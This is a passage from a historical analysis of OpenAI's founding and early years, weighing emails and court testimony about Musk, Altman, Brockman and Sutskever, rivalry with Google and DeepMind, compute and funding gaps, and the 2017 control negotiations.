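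But he wrote it six months after Altman's proposal, while trying to think of a good name. He objected to DeepMind's approach and did not mention Google's ownership. The comparison with the ring would have fit just as well if DeepMind had still been independent in 2015, with Hassabis in sole charge. Digital Today's *OpenAI nearly named Freemind* says that Musk intended the name as a "philosophical counterweight" to DeepMind. That seems to be a journalist's summary, since Musk's own phrase was "the opposite".

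In the same message he called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and said that "action should follow belief". He was prepared to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla, and to admit his involvement publicly. So he was also worried about AI in general.

The search for a name continued for a couple of weeks. On 23 November Brockman offered Axon, AI Summer and Difference Engine, in an exchange reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Musk thought Axon sounded too much like Exxon. He still liked Freemind, and "Freeman", after the hero of the video game *Half-Life*, because it suggested "maximum freedom of action for humanity". This time he didn't mention DeepMind. Brockman then proposed Cogito, Latin for "I think", and Musk said he would support it. On 3 December he suggested calling the laboratory the Open AI Institute.

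### Writing for recruits

Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on 8 December. Musk wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, as an extension of every individual's will, so that its power was "not overly concentrated". Altman shortened this to say that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In their drafts, both men warned readers that the pay would be low compared with what others offered, but neither named those others.

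Musk said, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He wasn't sure that Brockman understood this, but Brockman had told him in November that the message should appeal to researchers. Brockman also said he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. Many of the people they wanted worked at Google or Facebook, and might have disliked reading that their employer was a threat to humanity.

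The drafts were therefore written partly to recruit people, so by themselves they are weak evidence of anyone's motives. But Musk had said much the same about concentrated power privately in the Freemind email two weeks earlier, which makes it easier to believe that he meant what he wrote in the drafts.

### The contest for Sutskever

Sutskever was the most important recruit. Musk said in his 2023 interview that the contest to recruit him was "mostly Demis on one side and me on the other", and that Sutskever went back and forth before agreeing. Musk called it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had, and "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful".

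Sutskever worked at Google Brain and not for Hassabis, although Local News Matters places him at DeepMind. If Hassabis led the effort to keep Sutskever, he was acting for Google as a whole, and Musk had some reason to treat Google and DeepMind as a single opponent.

Brockman testified instead that he had done most of the persuading. He said Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and finally said yes in a text message to Brockman just before the announcement. Both men had a reason to claim credit. Musk wanted to show the jury how much he had done for OpenAI, and Brockman was defending himself against Musk.

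The emails of 11 December support Brockman on the last step in recruiting Sutskever. That morning Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", which he wouldn't have asked if Sutskever had just told him. Altman replied at 12:15 that Sutskever was committed and "just gave his word". Musk may still have done a lot of the earlier persuading, which would have been by phone or in person. In the same exchange he offered to call anyone who was uncertain and said this was his absolute top priority.

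While Google still employed him, Sutskever helped to plan a competitor to it for some time before he agreed to join. Altman's plan of 20 November already made Sutskever a director, and four days later Brockman asked his opinion of the name Cogito.

Altman had opened the exchange that day by writing that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the recruits felt great and were saying "bring on the deepmind offers".

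OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch, and asked each member to promise to ignore counteroffers. Brockman listed the new salaries in an email to Musk in February 2016, along with what competitors were paying. The figure for Sutskever below comes from WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

| Who | Pay or offer per year | From |
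|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (offer) | Google |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million (verbal offer) | Facebook |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (current pay) | Facebook |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly in stock (current pay) | Google |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (offer) | DeepMind |
| Founding team, before launch | $175,000 plus Y Combinator shares | OpenAI |
| Founding team, after launch | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares | OpenAI |

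DeepMind's only offer on the list was not massive. Schulman thought he could easily get it up to $300,000, but even that would have been close to the salary OpenAI paid after the raise. Google and Facebook were far more generous. Brockman didn't say when DeepMind made the offer, and it may have improved its terms later. But Altman's warning was second-hand, he was using it to ask for money, and the published emails don't record that the counteroffers ever arrived.

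Sutskever turned down an offer of more than 20 times the salary that OpenAI paid its founding team after the raise. The shares may eventually have made up some of the difference, but nobody could have counted on that in 2015. His choice is better evidence of belief in the project than anything in the drafts, though it doesn't show what he believed about Google.

### The announcement

OpenAI announced itself at 1:30 that afternoon. Its blog post, *Introducing OpenAI*, described a nonprofit research company that would work for everyone's good and not have to earn money for investors. It named Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It also gave the $1 billion funding figure, and added that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

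The post does not present Google or DeepMind as a danger, or as a reason for starting the laboratory. It says that when human-level AI comes within reach, it will be important to have a leading research institution that can put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Anyone who followed the field could have guessed that the founders were drawing a contrast with Google. Altman was more direct in an interview with Steven Levy that appeared the same day, saying that OpenAI's work would be usable by everyone instead of just Google.

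The founders' public reasons were therefore fairly similar to their private ones, and the main difference was that the public ones left out the names. Even in an email to the new staff that afternoon, Musk didn't name the competitors, writing only that OpenAI was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by "organizations you know well". Google seems to have understood anyway. In May 2016 its policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Brockman told Musk that he planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping things proprietary.

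OpenAI's public and private messages differed more on openness. The announcement presented openness as a benefit to the world. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, and gave "recruitment purposes" as a reason.

### Who named whom

| Date in 2015 | Writer | Company named | In what connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman | Google | Someone else should build AI first |
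| 24 June | Altman, Musk | none | Mission and governance |
| October | Altman | Facebook | Zuckerberg unlikely to donate |
| 22 November | Musk | Google, Facebook | How much OpenAI should say it has |
| About 22 November | Musk | DeepMind | The opposite of "Freemind" |
| 8 December | Musk, Altman | none | Drafts of the announcement |
| 11 December | Altman | DeepMind | Expected counteroffers |

Axios writes that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. The 2015 emails support the claim about Google. The written evidence about Hassabis himself begins only in 2016, so for 2015 that part of the claim rests on Brockman's memory of the dinner.

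Musk's shares in DeepMind don't come up in any of these messages, nor does his attempt to stop the sale. He may have had no reason to mention them, since Altman probably knew the story and people planning a new company don't usually remind each other of old defeats. The lawyers who chose the exhibits also had little reason to include emails on the subject. But Musk didn't write in the released emails that he helped start OpenAI because he was angry at losing DeepMind, so that claim rests on what people told journalists years later.

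## OpenAI as a counterweight: the idea and the record to 2018

In 2015 Altman and Musk wrote about building AI before Google did and about spreading its power widely. Musk has since said he wanted OpenAI to balance Google, which is a slightly different aim. His earliest known written use of the word "counterweight" is from 1 February 2018, when he argued that OpenAI couldn't serve as a counterweight to Google.

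### What a counterweight has to do

A counterweight is a second laboratory strong enough to stop the leading one from deciding alone how to build and use AGI. It must be nearly as capable as the leader, because a government or customer unhappy with Google can't turn to a laboratory that is five years behind. It also needs a different owner, and it has to restrain the leader, for instance by exposing dangers the leader would rather hide, because two equally strong companies that behave equally badly don't check each other. In November 2018 Musk said OpenAI's purpose was to "keep Google honest".

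In March 2016, a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI wanted to put the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check.

Acting as a counterweight to Google is a different aim from building AI first. Altman had proposed in May 2015 that somebody other than Google should build it first, but a laboratory that did so by a wide margin would itself need a counterweight. Sutskever moved from the first aim to the second in a plan he sent Musk in July 2017, which OpenAI later published. He wrote that one new computer chip could put OpenAI on an "almost equal footing with Google", and then that exclusive access to another would put it "far ahead of the competition".

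Giving the technology to everyone is different again, because "everyone" includes Google, so a counterweight to Google may have to keep some research secret. The same month, Sutskever reported with some pride that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run obstacle courses. Six months later, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free".

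The best argument that Google's purchase of DeepMind made OpenAI necessary is that a counterweight to Google needed a different owner. DeepMind and Google Brain had different owners until January 2014. With about 75 employees and far less computing power than Google, DeepMind wasn't yet a counterweight, but it was the most promising candidate until Google bought it. None of the founders' published emails makes this argument, though, and by 2018 Musk was writing "DeepMind/Google", as if they had always been one opponent.

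### Musk's doubts in 2016

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might stay below 50%. He said in the same email that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he may have deliberately set the figure high. He was also urging his co-founders to show a "high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months.

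Sutskever was calmer. He replied that morning that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that such ideas came from top people. He considered large computer clusters well worth having but less important. If he was right, a small laboratory could counterbalance Google by hiring well, and OpenAI had just shown that it could hire well.

Also in 2016, Musk wrote an email comparing DeepMind to the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl. Digitpatrox and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* both quote the email but give no month. Musk concluded that "we need to step up our game dramatically", so he still thought OpenAI could catch up.

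By December 2016, within a year of OpenAI's launch, Musk was less sure and had begun to blame the nonprofit form. The Verge describes an exhibit from that month in which he told associates at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and OpenAI wasn't on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people felt less urgency. This is stronger evidence of his opinion than his messages to OpenAI's staff, since he wasn't trying to make the Neuralink people work harder at OpenAI. It also predates the 2017 talks about a for-profit company. Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit form.

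### 600 chips against 100,000

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power a laboratory needed. Researchers train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do thousands of small calculations at once. He explained that nobody had previously been able to make many GPUs work efficiently on a single experiment, so Google's huge stock of them let it run more experiments than a university could, but not larger ones. Several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, which allowed an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

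In July he added that breakthroughs had consistently come from networks that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are doing if they wait much longer for a result. The number of chips therefore limits how large a network they can usefully study. If the work divides evenly, an experiment that takes ten days on 5,000 chips takes 83 days on 600, the number OpenAI had. It takes half a day on 100,000, the number he estimated Google Brain had.

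| What | OpenAI | Competitor | Who estimated the competitor's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, July 2017 | 600 | about 100,000 at Google Brain | Sutskever |
| GPUs, July 2017 | 600 | 15,000–20,000 at Facebook's AI laboratory | Sutskever |
| Money, 2016 | about $13 million in revenue | about $250 million in running costs at DeepMind, excluding computing | Karpathy |
| Money, 2017 | about $33 million in revenue | perhaps $500 million a year at DeepMind by early 2018 | Karpathy |

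The revenue figures come from The Verge's summary of OpenAI's tax returns. The 2016 figure probably understates the money OpenAI had, because Musk alone gave $15.4 million that year and some of the donations went through a Y Combinator charity.

Sutskever's figures imply that Google Brain had 167 GPUs for every one at OpenAI. He was guessing at a competitor's equipment in a message that asked for money, so he may have overstated Brain's total, but even if he overstated it fourfold, the gap would still have been about 40 to one. DeepMind was less well supplied. Sutskever thought DeepMind gave each researcher about 50 GPUs for ordinary work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, and he had heard that Brain's experiments sometimes used up DeepMind's share. OpenAI's computing disadvantage was therefore mostly against Google, and would have existed even if Google had never bought DeepMind.

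Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs, as many as DeepMind had rented for AlphaGo. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run. The purchase price works out to roughly $2,700 for each extra chip. Google was still buying chips, and matching Google Brain's existing supply at that price would have cost about $270 million.

### The missing billion

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, but by February 2016 its founders were working with a much smaller budget. According to an exchange in the exhibits, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would provide $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. The total of $35 million a year was about a seventh of what Karpathy thought DeepMind was spending, excluding computing.

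Musk gave OpenAI $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020, according to Big Technology. He testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In March 2023 he had said on social media that he gave about $100 million. The $38 million was less than 4% of the announced $1 billion. Other donors gave somewhat more than $90 million, so keeping his promise to cover the rest would have cost Musk around $900 million.

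Musk had some excuse, since OpenAI had never expected to spend the billion quickly and the founders fell out before it needed the rest. He also helped in other ways, such as asking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for one of the first units of a new supercomputer.

OpenAI also got computing power cheaply from Microsoft, which in September 2016 offered $60 million worth for $10 million, provided that OpenAI tested and "evangelized" its products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotional clause. He also wanted no contract at all, so that either side could leave at any time. This would have kept OpenAI free of obligations to a large company, but it would also have let Microsoft cut off the computing power whenever it liked. For at least part of its early life, OpenAI also rented computing power from Google, the company it was supposed to restrain.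 In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing "from Google to Microsoft".

Musk himself widened the gap. He hired Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla in June 2017, writing that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In August his money manager, Jared Birchall, asked whether to keep withholding the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk said yes. In October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to recruit from OpenAI. These actions don't explain a gap of 167 to one, but Musk had been withholding some of OpenAI's money and drawing away some of its people for months before he declared that it was failing.

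### Investors or a carmaker

Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. At $35 million a year, OpenAI would have taken nearly three centuries to raise $10 billion. A charity could only ask for donations, while a company could offer investors a share of the possible profits from AGI, which were enormous. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

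This was the practical case for a for-profit OpenAI, and for a time Musk seems to have accepted it. After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk had said the nonprofit was right early on but might not be now. OpenAI published the text to embarrass Musk, but Brockman had sent it that same evening to Zilis, who worked for Musk and could easily have checked it with him. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a company making both AI and hardware, and eventually a government project. The talks broke down in September over who would control the company.

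The founders next considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about the side effects, and Musk decided that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it held one.

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called the paper count an imperfect measure. Forty-two minutes later Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he could see only two options, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work.

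Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. He preferred to count demonstrations of working systems, and thought there had been two major ones in five years. One was DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go. The other was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which had beaten the world's best players in one-against-one matches the previous August. The list favored OpenAI, because he left out AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol. But he was right that the number of conference papers a lab published was a poor guide to who would build AGI.

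Karpathy's reply late that night focused on money instead. He pointed out that DeepMind's $250 million was a small expense for Alphabet, which had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient, because the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s and anyone could copy a published improvement. He thought OpenAI could become a company, but building a product would distract its researchers, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He therefore suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car within two or three years, and the extra sales would pay for AGI research.

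Musk forwarded this at 3:52 a.m. and commented that Karpathy was exactly right. He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small, though not zero.

The plan had obvious weaknesses. It relied on Tesla as a cash cow, but Tesla lost almost $2 billion in 2017 and did not have a fully self-driving car on sale three years later. Both men also worked at Tesla. Tesla could have been a counterweight to Google because its ownership was separate, but it was a public company with a dominant founder, the kind of company Musk had objected to leaving AGI with. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned him in September 2017 that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't fit OpenAI's mission.

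They turned the merger down, and Musk left. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Daily Dot, he said Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor. In February 2018 he still believed in a counterweight, but no longer believed OpenAI would provide it.

### "Not 1%"

That month Musk texted Zilis that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI". He was partly predicting how OpenAI would do without him, and his plan to move three or four of its people to Tesla made that prediction more likely to come true.

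Musk explained the change in an email to Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve, in November 2018. He had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to be an "effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and was trying through Tesla instead, which he thought had at least a "dark horse chance". On 26 December, he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions every year or should forget it.

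According to PC Gamer, Musk included a link to a New York Times article about AlphaZero's success at chess. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. Altman answered that "none of us want to be Bezos here!" and asked to meet to discuss raising the percentage. Altman thought OpenAI had a good plan and a path to the money but was carrying it out too slowly. Musk replied that OpenAI wasn't a serious counterweight and would "only get further behind".

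In August 2026, Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google's progress under Hassabis had earlier led OpenAI to declare a "code red", Fortune reported, so the lead has gone back and forth. OpenAI and Google are close enough in strength for either to be a counterweight to the other.

Musk's 0% estimate applied only if there was no "dramatic change in execution and resources", so it was less wrong than it looks. OpenAI made such a change in 2019. In March it created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman agreed with Musk about the cost, texting him in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars". Musk also predicted, without any condition, that OpenAI would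 only fall further behind, and he was wrong about that.

Musk also overlooked a clue to OpenAI's later success. On 17 December 2018, nine days before the 0% email, Altman sent him an update that began with Dota and robot hands. Further down, Altman mentioned fast progress on language and hoped that within a year OpenAI could "generate short stories and a good dialogue bot". In fairness to Musk, Altman gave this no more prominence than the robot hands. Musk replied, "Sounds good." Four years later, a dialogue bot, ChatGPT, left Google trying to catch up with OpenAI.

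### Does a second laboratory make AGI safer?

When Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff in February 2018, a young researcher named Joshua Achiam told him that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded like a reckless race. Musk called Achiam a jackass. The story comes from Achiam's testimony, reported in 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Achiam was an OpenAI employee testifying in OpenAI's defence eight years later, but 50 or 60 people had been in the room, and colleagues had given him a trophy in the shape of a donkey's hindquarters to mark the occasion. (The judge declined to keep it as evidence.)

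Achiam's objection applies to OpenAI as well as to Tesla. It is also the main reason to prefer a single project, which can stop for safety tests without being overtaken. A counterweight has to be close behind the leader, so the more effective it is, the more pressure it puts on both laboratories to hurry. Musk made the problem worse by treating haste as a virtue, and he complained that people at the nonprofit didn't feel enough urgency.

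The condition for founding a new laboratory, p · (n − g) > c, weighs the expected gain from its winning against the harm from the race. It leaves out the benefit of a counterweight. Let b be the improvement that comes from the leader behaving better because it has a strong competitor, even if the competitor never wins. The new laboratory then helps when

p · (n − g) + b > c

If the first term adds two percentage points and the race subtracts three, the laboratory is worth founding only if its restraining effect adds more than one. Unfortunately, the restraining effect and the harm from racing both grow as the laboratories draw level. With 600 GPUs, OpenAI probably did little to restrain or hurry Google before 2018.

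### Hassabis's objection

Hassabis made a related argument in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, although he criticized OpenAI's openness, not its existence. He referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay Scott Alexander had published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's launch, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the email with Hassabis's name restored.

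Alexander treated openness as a trade-off. If everyone has the designs, nobody can gain great power by owning the only AI. But the most careless person can use them too, and will be the first to skip precautions. The danger depends on how fast AI improves. In a hard takeoff, a machine of roughly human ability improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses people, perhaps within days. Nobody would have time to learn from a mistake or respond to somebody else's.

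Sutskever accepted this reasoning when he suggested that OpenAI become less open over time. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the published messages, neither Musk nor Sutskever replies to Hassabis.

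Sutskever's reply addressed the danger of openness but left a problem with the idea of OpenAI as a counterweight. If takeoff takes a few days, a laboratory two months behind cannot check the leader, whose machine will be out of reach before the second laboratory finishes its own. Brockman's idea that many similar agents would restrain one another works only if progress is slow enough for them to stay similar. OpenAI's plan to keep its science to itself also made it harder to say how it would differ from DeepMind, apart from having a different owner and better intentions.

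### The replies

A defender of OpenAI could say that Google alone would have been no safer. Google answered to shareholders, and its safety board, which DeepMind's founders had demanded, met once. A project without competitors can take its time, but nothing forces it to, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. A competitor has experts who can recognise a false assurance, and it gives worried researchers somewhere else to work.

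A little evidence suggests that OpenAI affected its competitors' conduct early on. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, a group through which large technology companies discuss the responsible use of AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He meant this as an insult and gave no proof. But if he was right, Hassabis promoted cooperation on safety partly because OpenAI existed, which is the kind of effect a counterweight is meant to have.

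The single project may also never have been possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company was following DeepMind's progress from around 2015 and looking for a way to take part. If Sutskever's estimate was right, Facebook had 25 to 33 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017, so on hardware alone it was a much better counterweight to Google. But Musk had little reason to trust Facebook, since Zuckerberg had dismissed his fears of AI as hysterical.

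These replies mainly address Musk's fear that someone would misuse an obedient AGI. They do much less about his fear that an AGI would escape everyone's control, because a second laboratory adds another place where that could happen and gives both laboratories less time to prevent it.

Competitors could avoid the race by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law may prevent this. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, had coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. The suit doesn't prove that they did, but it shows a drawback of having several owners, since a single company can slow down without anyone accusing it of conspiracy.

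In the charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would end the race at the most dangerous moment, but it would also remove the counterweight just when the leader was about to become most powerful. The promise depended heavily on whether the leader shared OpenAI's values, which OpenAI would judge for itself. Altman sent Musk a draft a week before publication, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." The draft didn't exclude DeepMind from the promise of help, although Musk had spent two years warning that DeepMind might win.

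## Other explanations for the founding, and the test of dates

Musk has often said that he helped start OpenAI because of Google. He may be sincere and still be wrong about how much difference Google made. His stated motive doesn't establish that Google was a sufficient cause, which would have produced OpenAI by itself, or a necessary cause, without which OpenAI would not have started.

Google's purchase of DeepMind wasn't enough by itself to lead to the founding of OpenAI. In the sixteen months after it, Musk talked about *The Terminator* on television and gave $10 million for safety research, but he didn't start a laboratory. It is harder to tell whether the purchase was necessary, because that depends on what he and Altman would have done if DeepMind had stayed independent. If one of the other explanations could account for the founding without the purchase, OpenAI might have started anyway.

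### Which events came early enough

Altman proposed the laboratory on 25 May 2015, and Musk agreed to the plan on 24 June. Later events could not have inspired the plan, but they could still have affected the launch, because the founders made several more decisions before December.

| Event | Date | Before Altman's proposal? | Before Musk agreed? | Before the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible early quarrel between Musk and Page | June 2013 | yes | yes | yes |
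| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | yes | yes | yes |
| Quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party | July 2015 | no | no | yes |
| DeepMind's safety board meets | August 2015 | no | no | yes |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | no | no | no |

The July party and the August meeting therefore can't have started OpenAI. They may have strengthened Musk's commitment, and could help explain why he offered in November to cover whatever other donors didn't give, or why he was so keen to recruit Sutskever.

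In the best-known account of the founding, published in 2023, before Altman's May email became public, Metz and colleagues make the party look like the start. They describe the quarrel, the end of the friendship, and then, "a few weeks later", the dinner in Menlo Park, which they say led to OpenAI. The dinner mattered because it brought in Brockman and Sutskever, but Musk and Altman already had a plan by then.

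Google's purchase of DeepMind passes the test because it came before May 2015, and so does a quarrel in 2013, if there was one. Passing proves very little, since any earlier event in Musk's life would pass too. The sixteen-month gap counts slightly against the purchase as an explanation, because people usually act on anger sooner. But Musk didn't propose the laboratory, so the gap may only reflect how long it took someone to ask him.

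### Fear of AI, whoever built it

If Musk simply feared AI, he should have worried about every laboratory, including his own, and he did. In April 2016 he asked Nvidia's chief executive for a supercomputer for OpenAI and described its goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions", according to The Verge.

Musk's fear of AI was also well established before Altman wrote to him. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he said AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". *Book excerpt* (2025), an extract from the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, reports that he met publishers in New York about writing a book on threats that could wipe out humanity. When a young researcher, Timnit Gebru, asked him at Stanford why AI worried him more than climate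 change, he said, "Climate change is bad, but it's not going to kill everyone."

Altman had a similar public record, and his concern about AI can be explained without a quarrel with Page. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Fear alone doesn't explain why they chose to build AI themselves, though. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can fund safety research, as Musk had already done, or campaign for regulation. Building it makes sense only if somebody worse will otherwise do so. In his May email, Altman named Google as the rival. The argument might have worked nearly as well with Facebook or Baidu, so this explanation requires a rival, but not necessarily DeepMind's owner.

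The founders also had practical reasons to emphasize safety. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground, and that to keep it they should put more effort into safety. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He probably believed this, but he was also explaining how a small laboratory could compete.

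### Musk's wish for control

OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Musk wanted AGI for himself. If that was why he helped found the laboratory, he would probably have asked for control at the start, but he asked for little. In June 2015 he accepted a plan that gave him one of five votes, and in November Altman offered him one of the first three seats on the board. He objected to the laboratory's ties to Y Combinator, but not to the number of seats.

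Musk did care about governance, which he had called critical in October 2015. In June 2016 he had Altman's name removed from the lease on OpenAI's building because he was personally liable for the rent. Sutskever was uneasy from early on, but he was worried about a difficult boss rather than a dictator. He texted Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them and make the work very stressful, and that this would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it". Lopatto and Lawler (2026) reported the text from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

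### The negotiation of 2017

That changed in August 2017, when the founders began to discuss who would own a for-profit OpenAI. On 11 August, Musk called OpenAI's victory at Dota 2 the "triggering event" for the next step. He offered to host a meeting at a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco.

Brockman testified that the first proposal was to divide the shares equally among Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself. Musk refused and said he could start another AI company the next day with one tweet. He then stopped his quarterly donations, which put pressure on the others, whether or not he intended it.

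On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept him having more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. He could be in charge for the first two or three years, but they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI after that. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

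The talks continued anyway. A message from 4 September describes Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. OpenAI names Zilis as the writer, which would make this an admission by someone on Musk's side. But the line completes an answer to a question Zilis had just asked, so Brockman probably wrote it.

Later that month Musk's money manager, Birchall, sent him a table of proposed shareholdings that gave Musk 51.20%, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and employees the rest. Birchall described it as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, so the two were willing at that point to give Musk a majority, however reluctantly.

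Sutskever had suggested three board seats for Musk and one each for the other founders. Musk asked for four in an email on 13 September, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would be a quarter of the total, which he called his minimum comfort level.

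Musk's arithmetic was right, since four seats out of seven is a majority and four out of 16 is 25%. But he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a new member, and Musk would have appointed four. If those four followed his wishes, he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked.

His majority of the shares was less secure. If the company had issued new shares equal to 3% of the enlarged total and Musk had bought none, his stake would have fallen from 51.20% to 49.7%. He was planning to bring in other investors, so his promise was believable about ownership. But ownership mattered less than control of the board, which would run the company.

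On 15 September, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The founders usually called this type of company a B-corp.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Five days later, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that he and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They still wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and make themselves "easily firable". But they had not thought carefully about what would happen if the company succeeded, because doing so had seemed arrogant.

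They objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control. They replied that he might change his mind, since he also said he hated being a chief executive, yet insisted on becoming one so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer stop anyone.

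They then applied Musk's fear of Hassabis to Musk himself. They wrote that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They could argue this without thinking badly of Musk, because he feared what Hassabis might do with an AGI, not anything Hassabis had done, and the same reasoning applied to anyone else who might control one.

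They also told Altman they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he was trying to achieve, or why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and credited Altman with standing his ground on long-term control while they were ready to ignore it.

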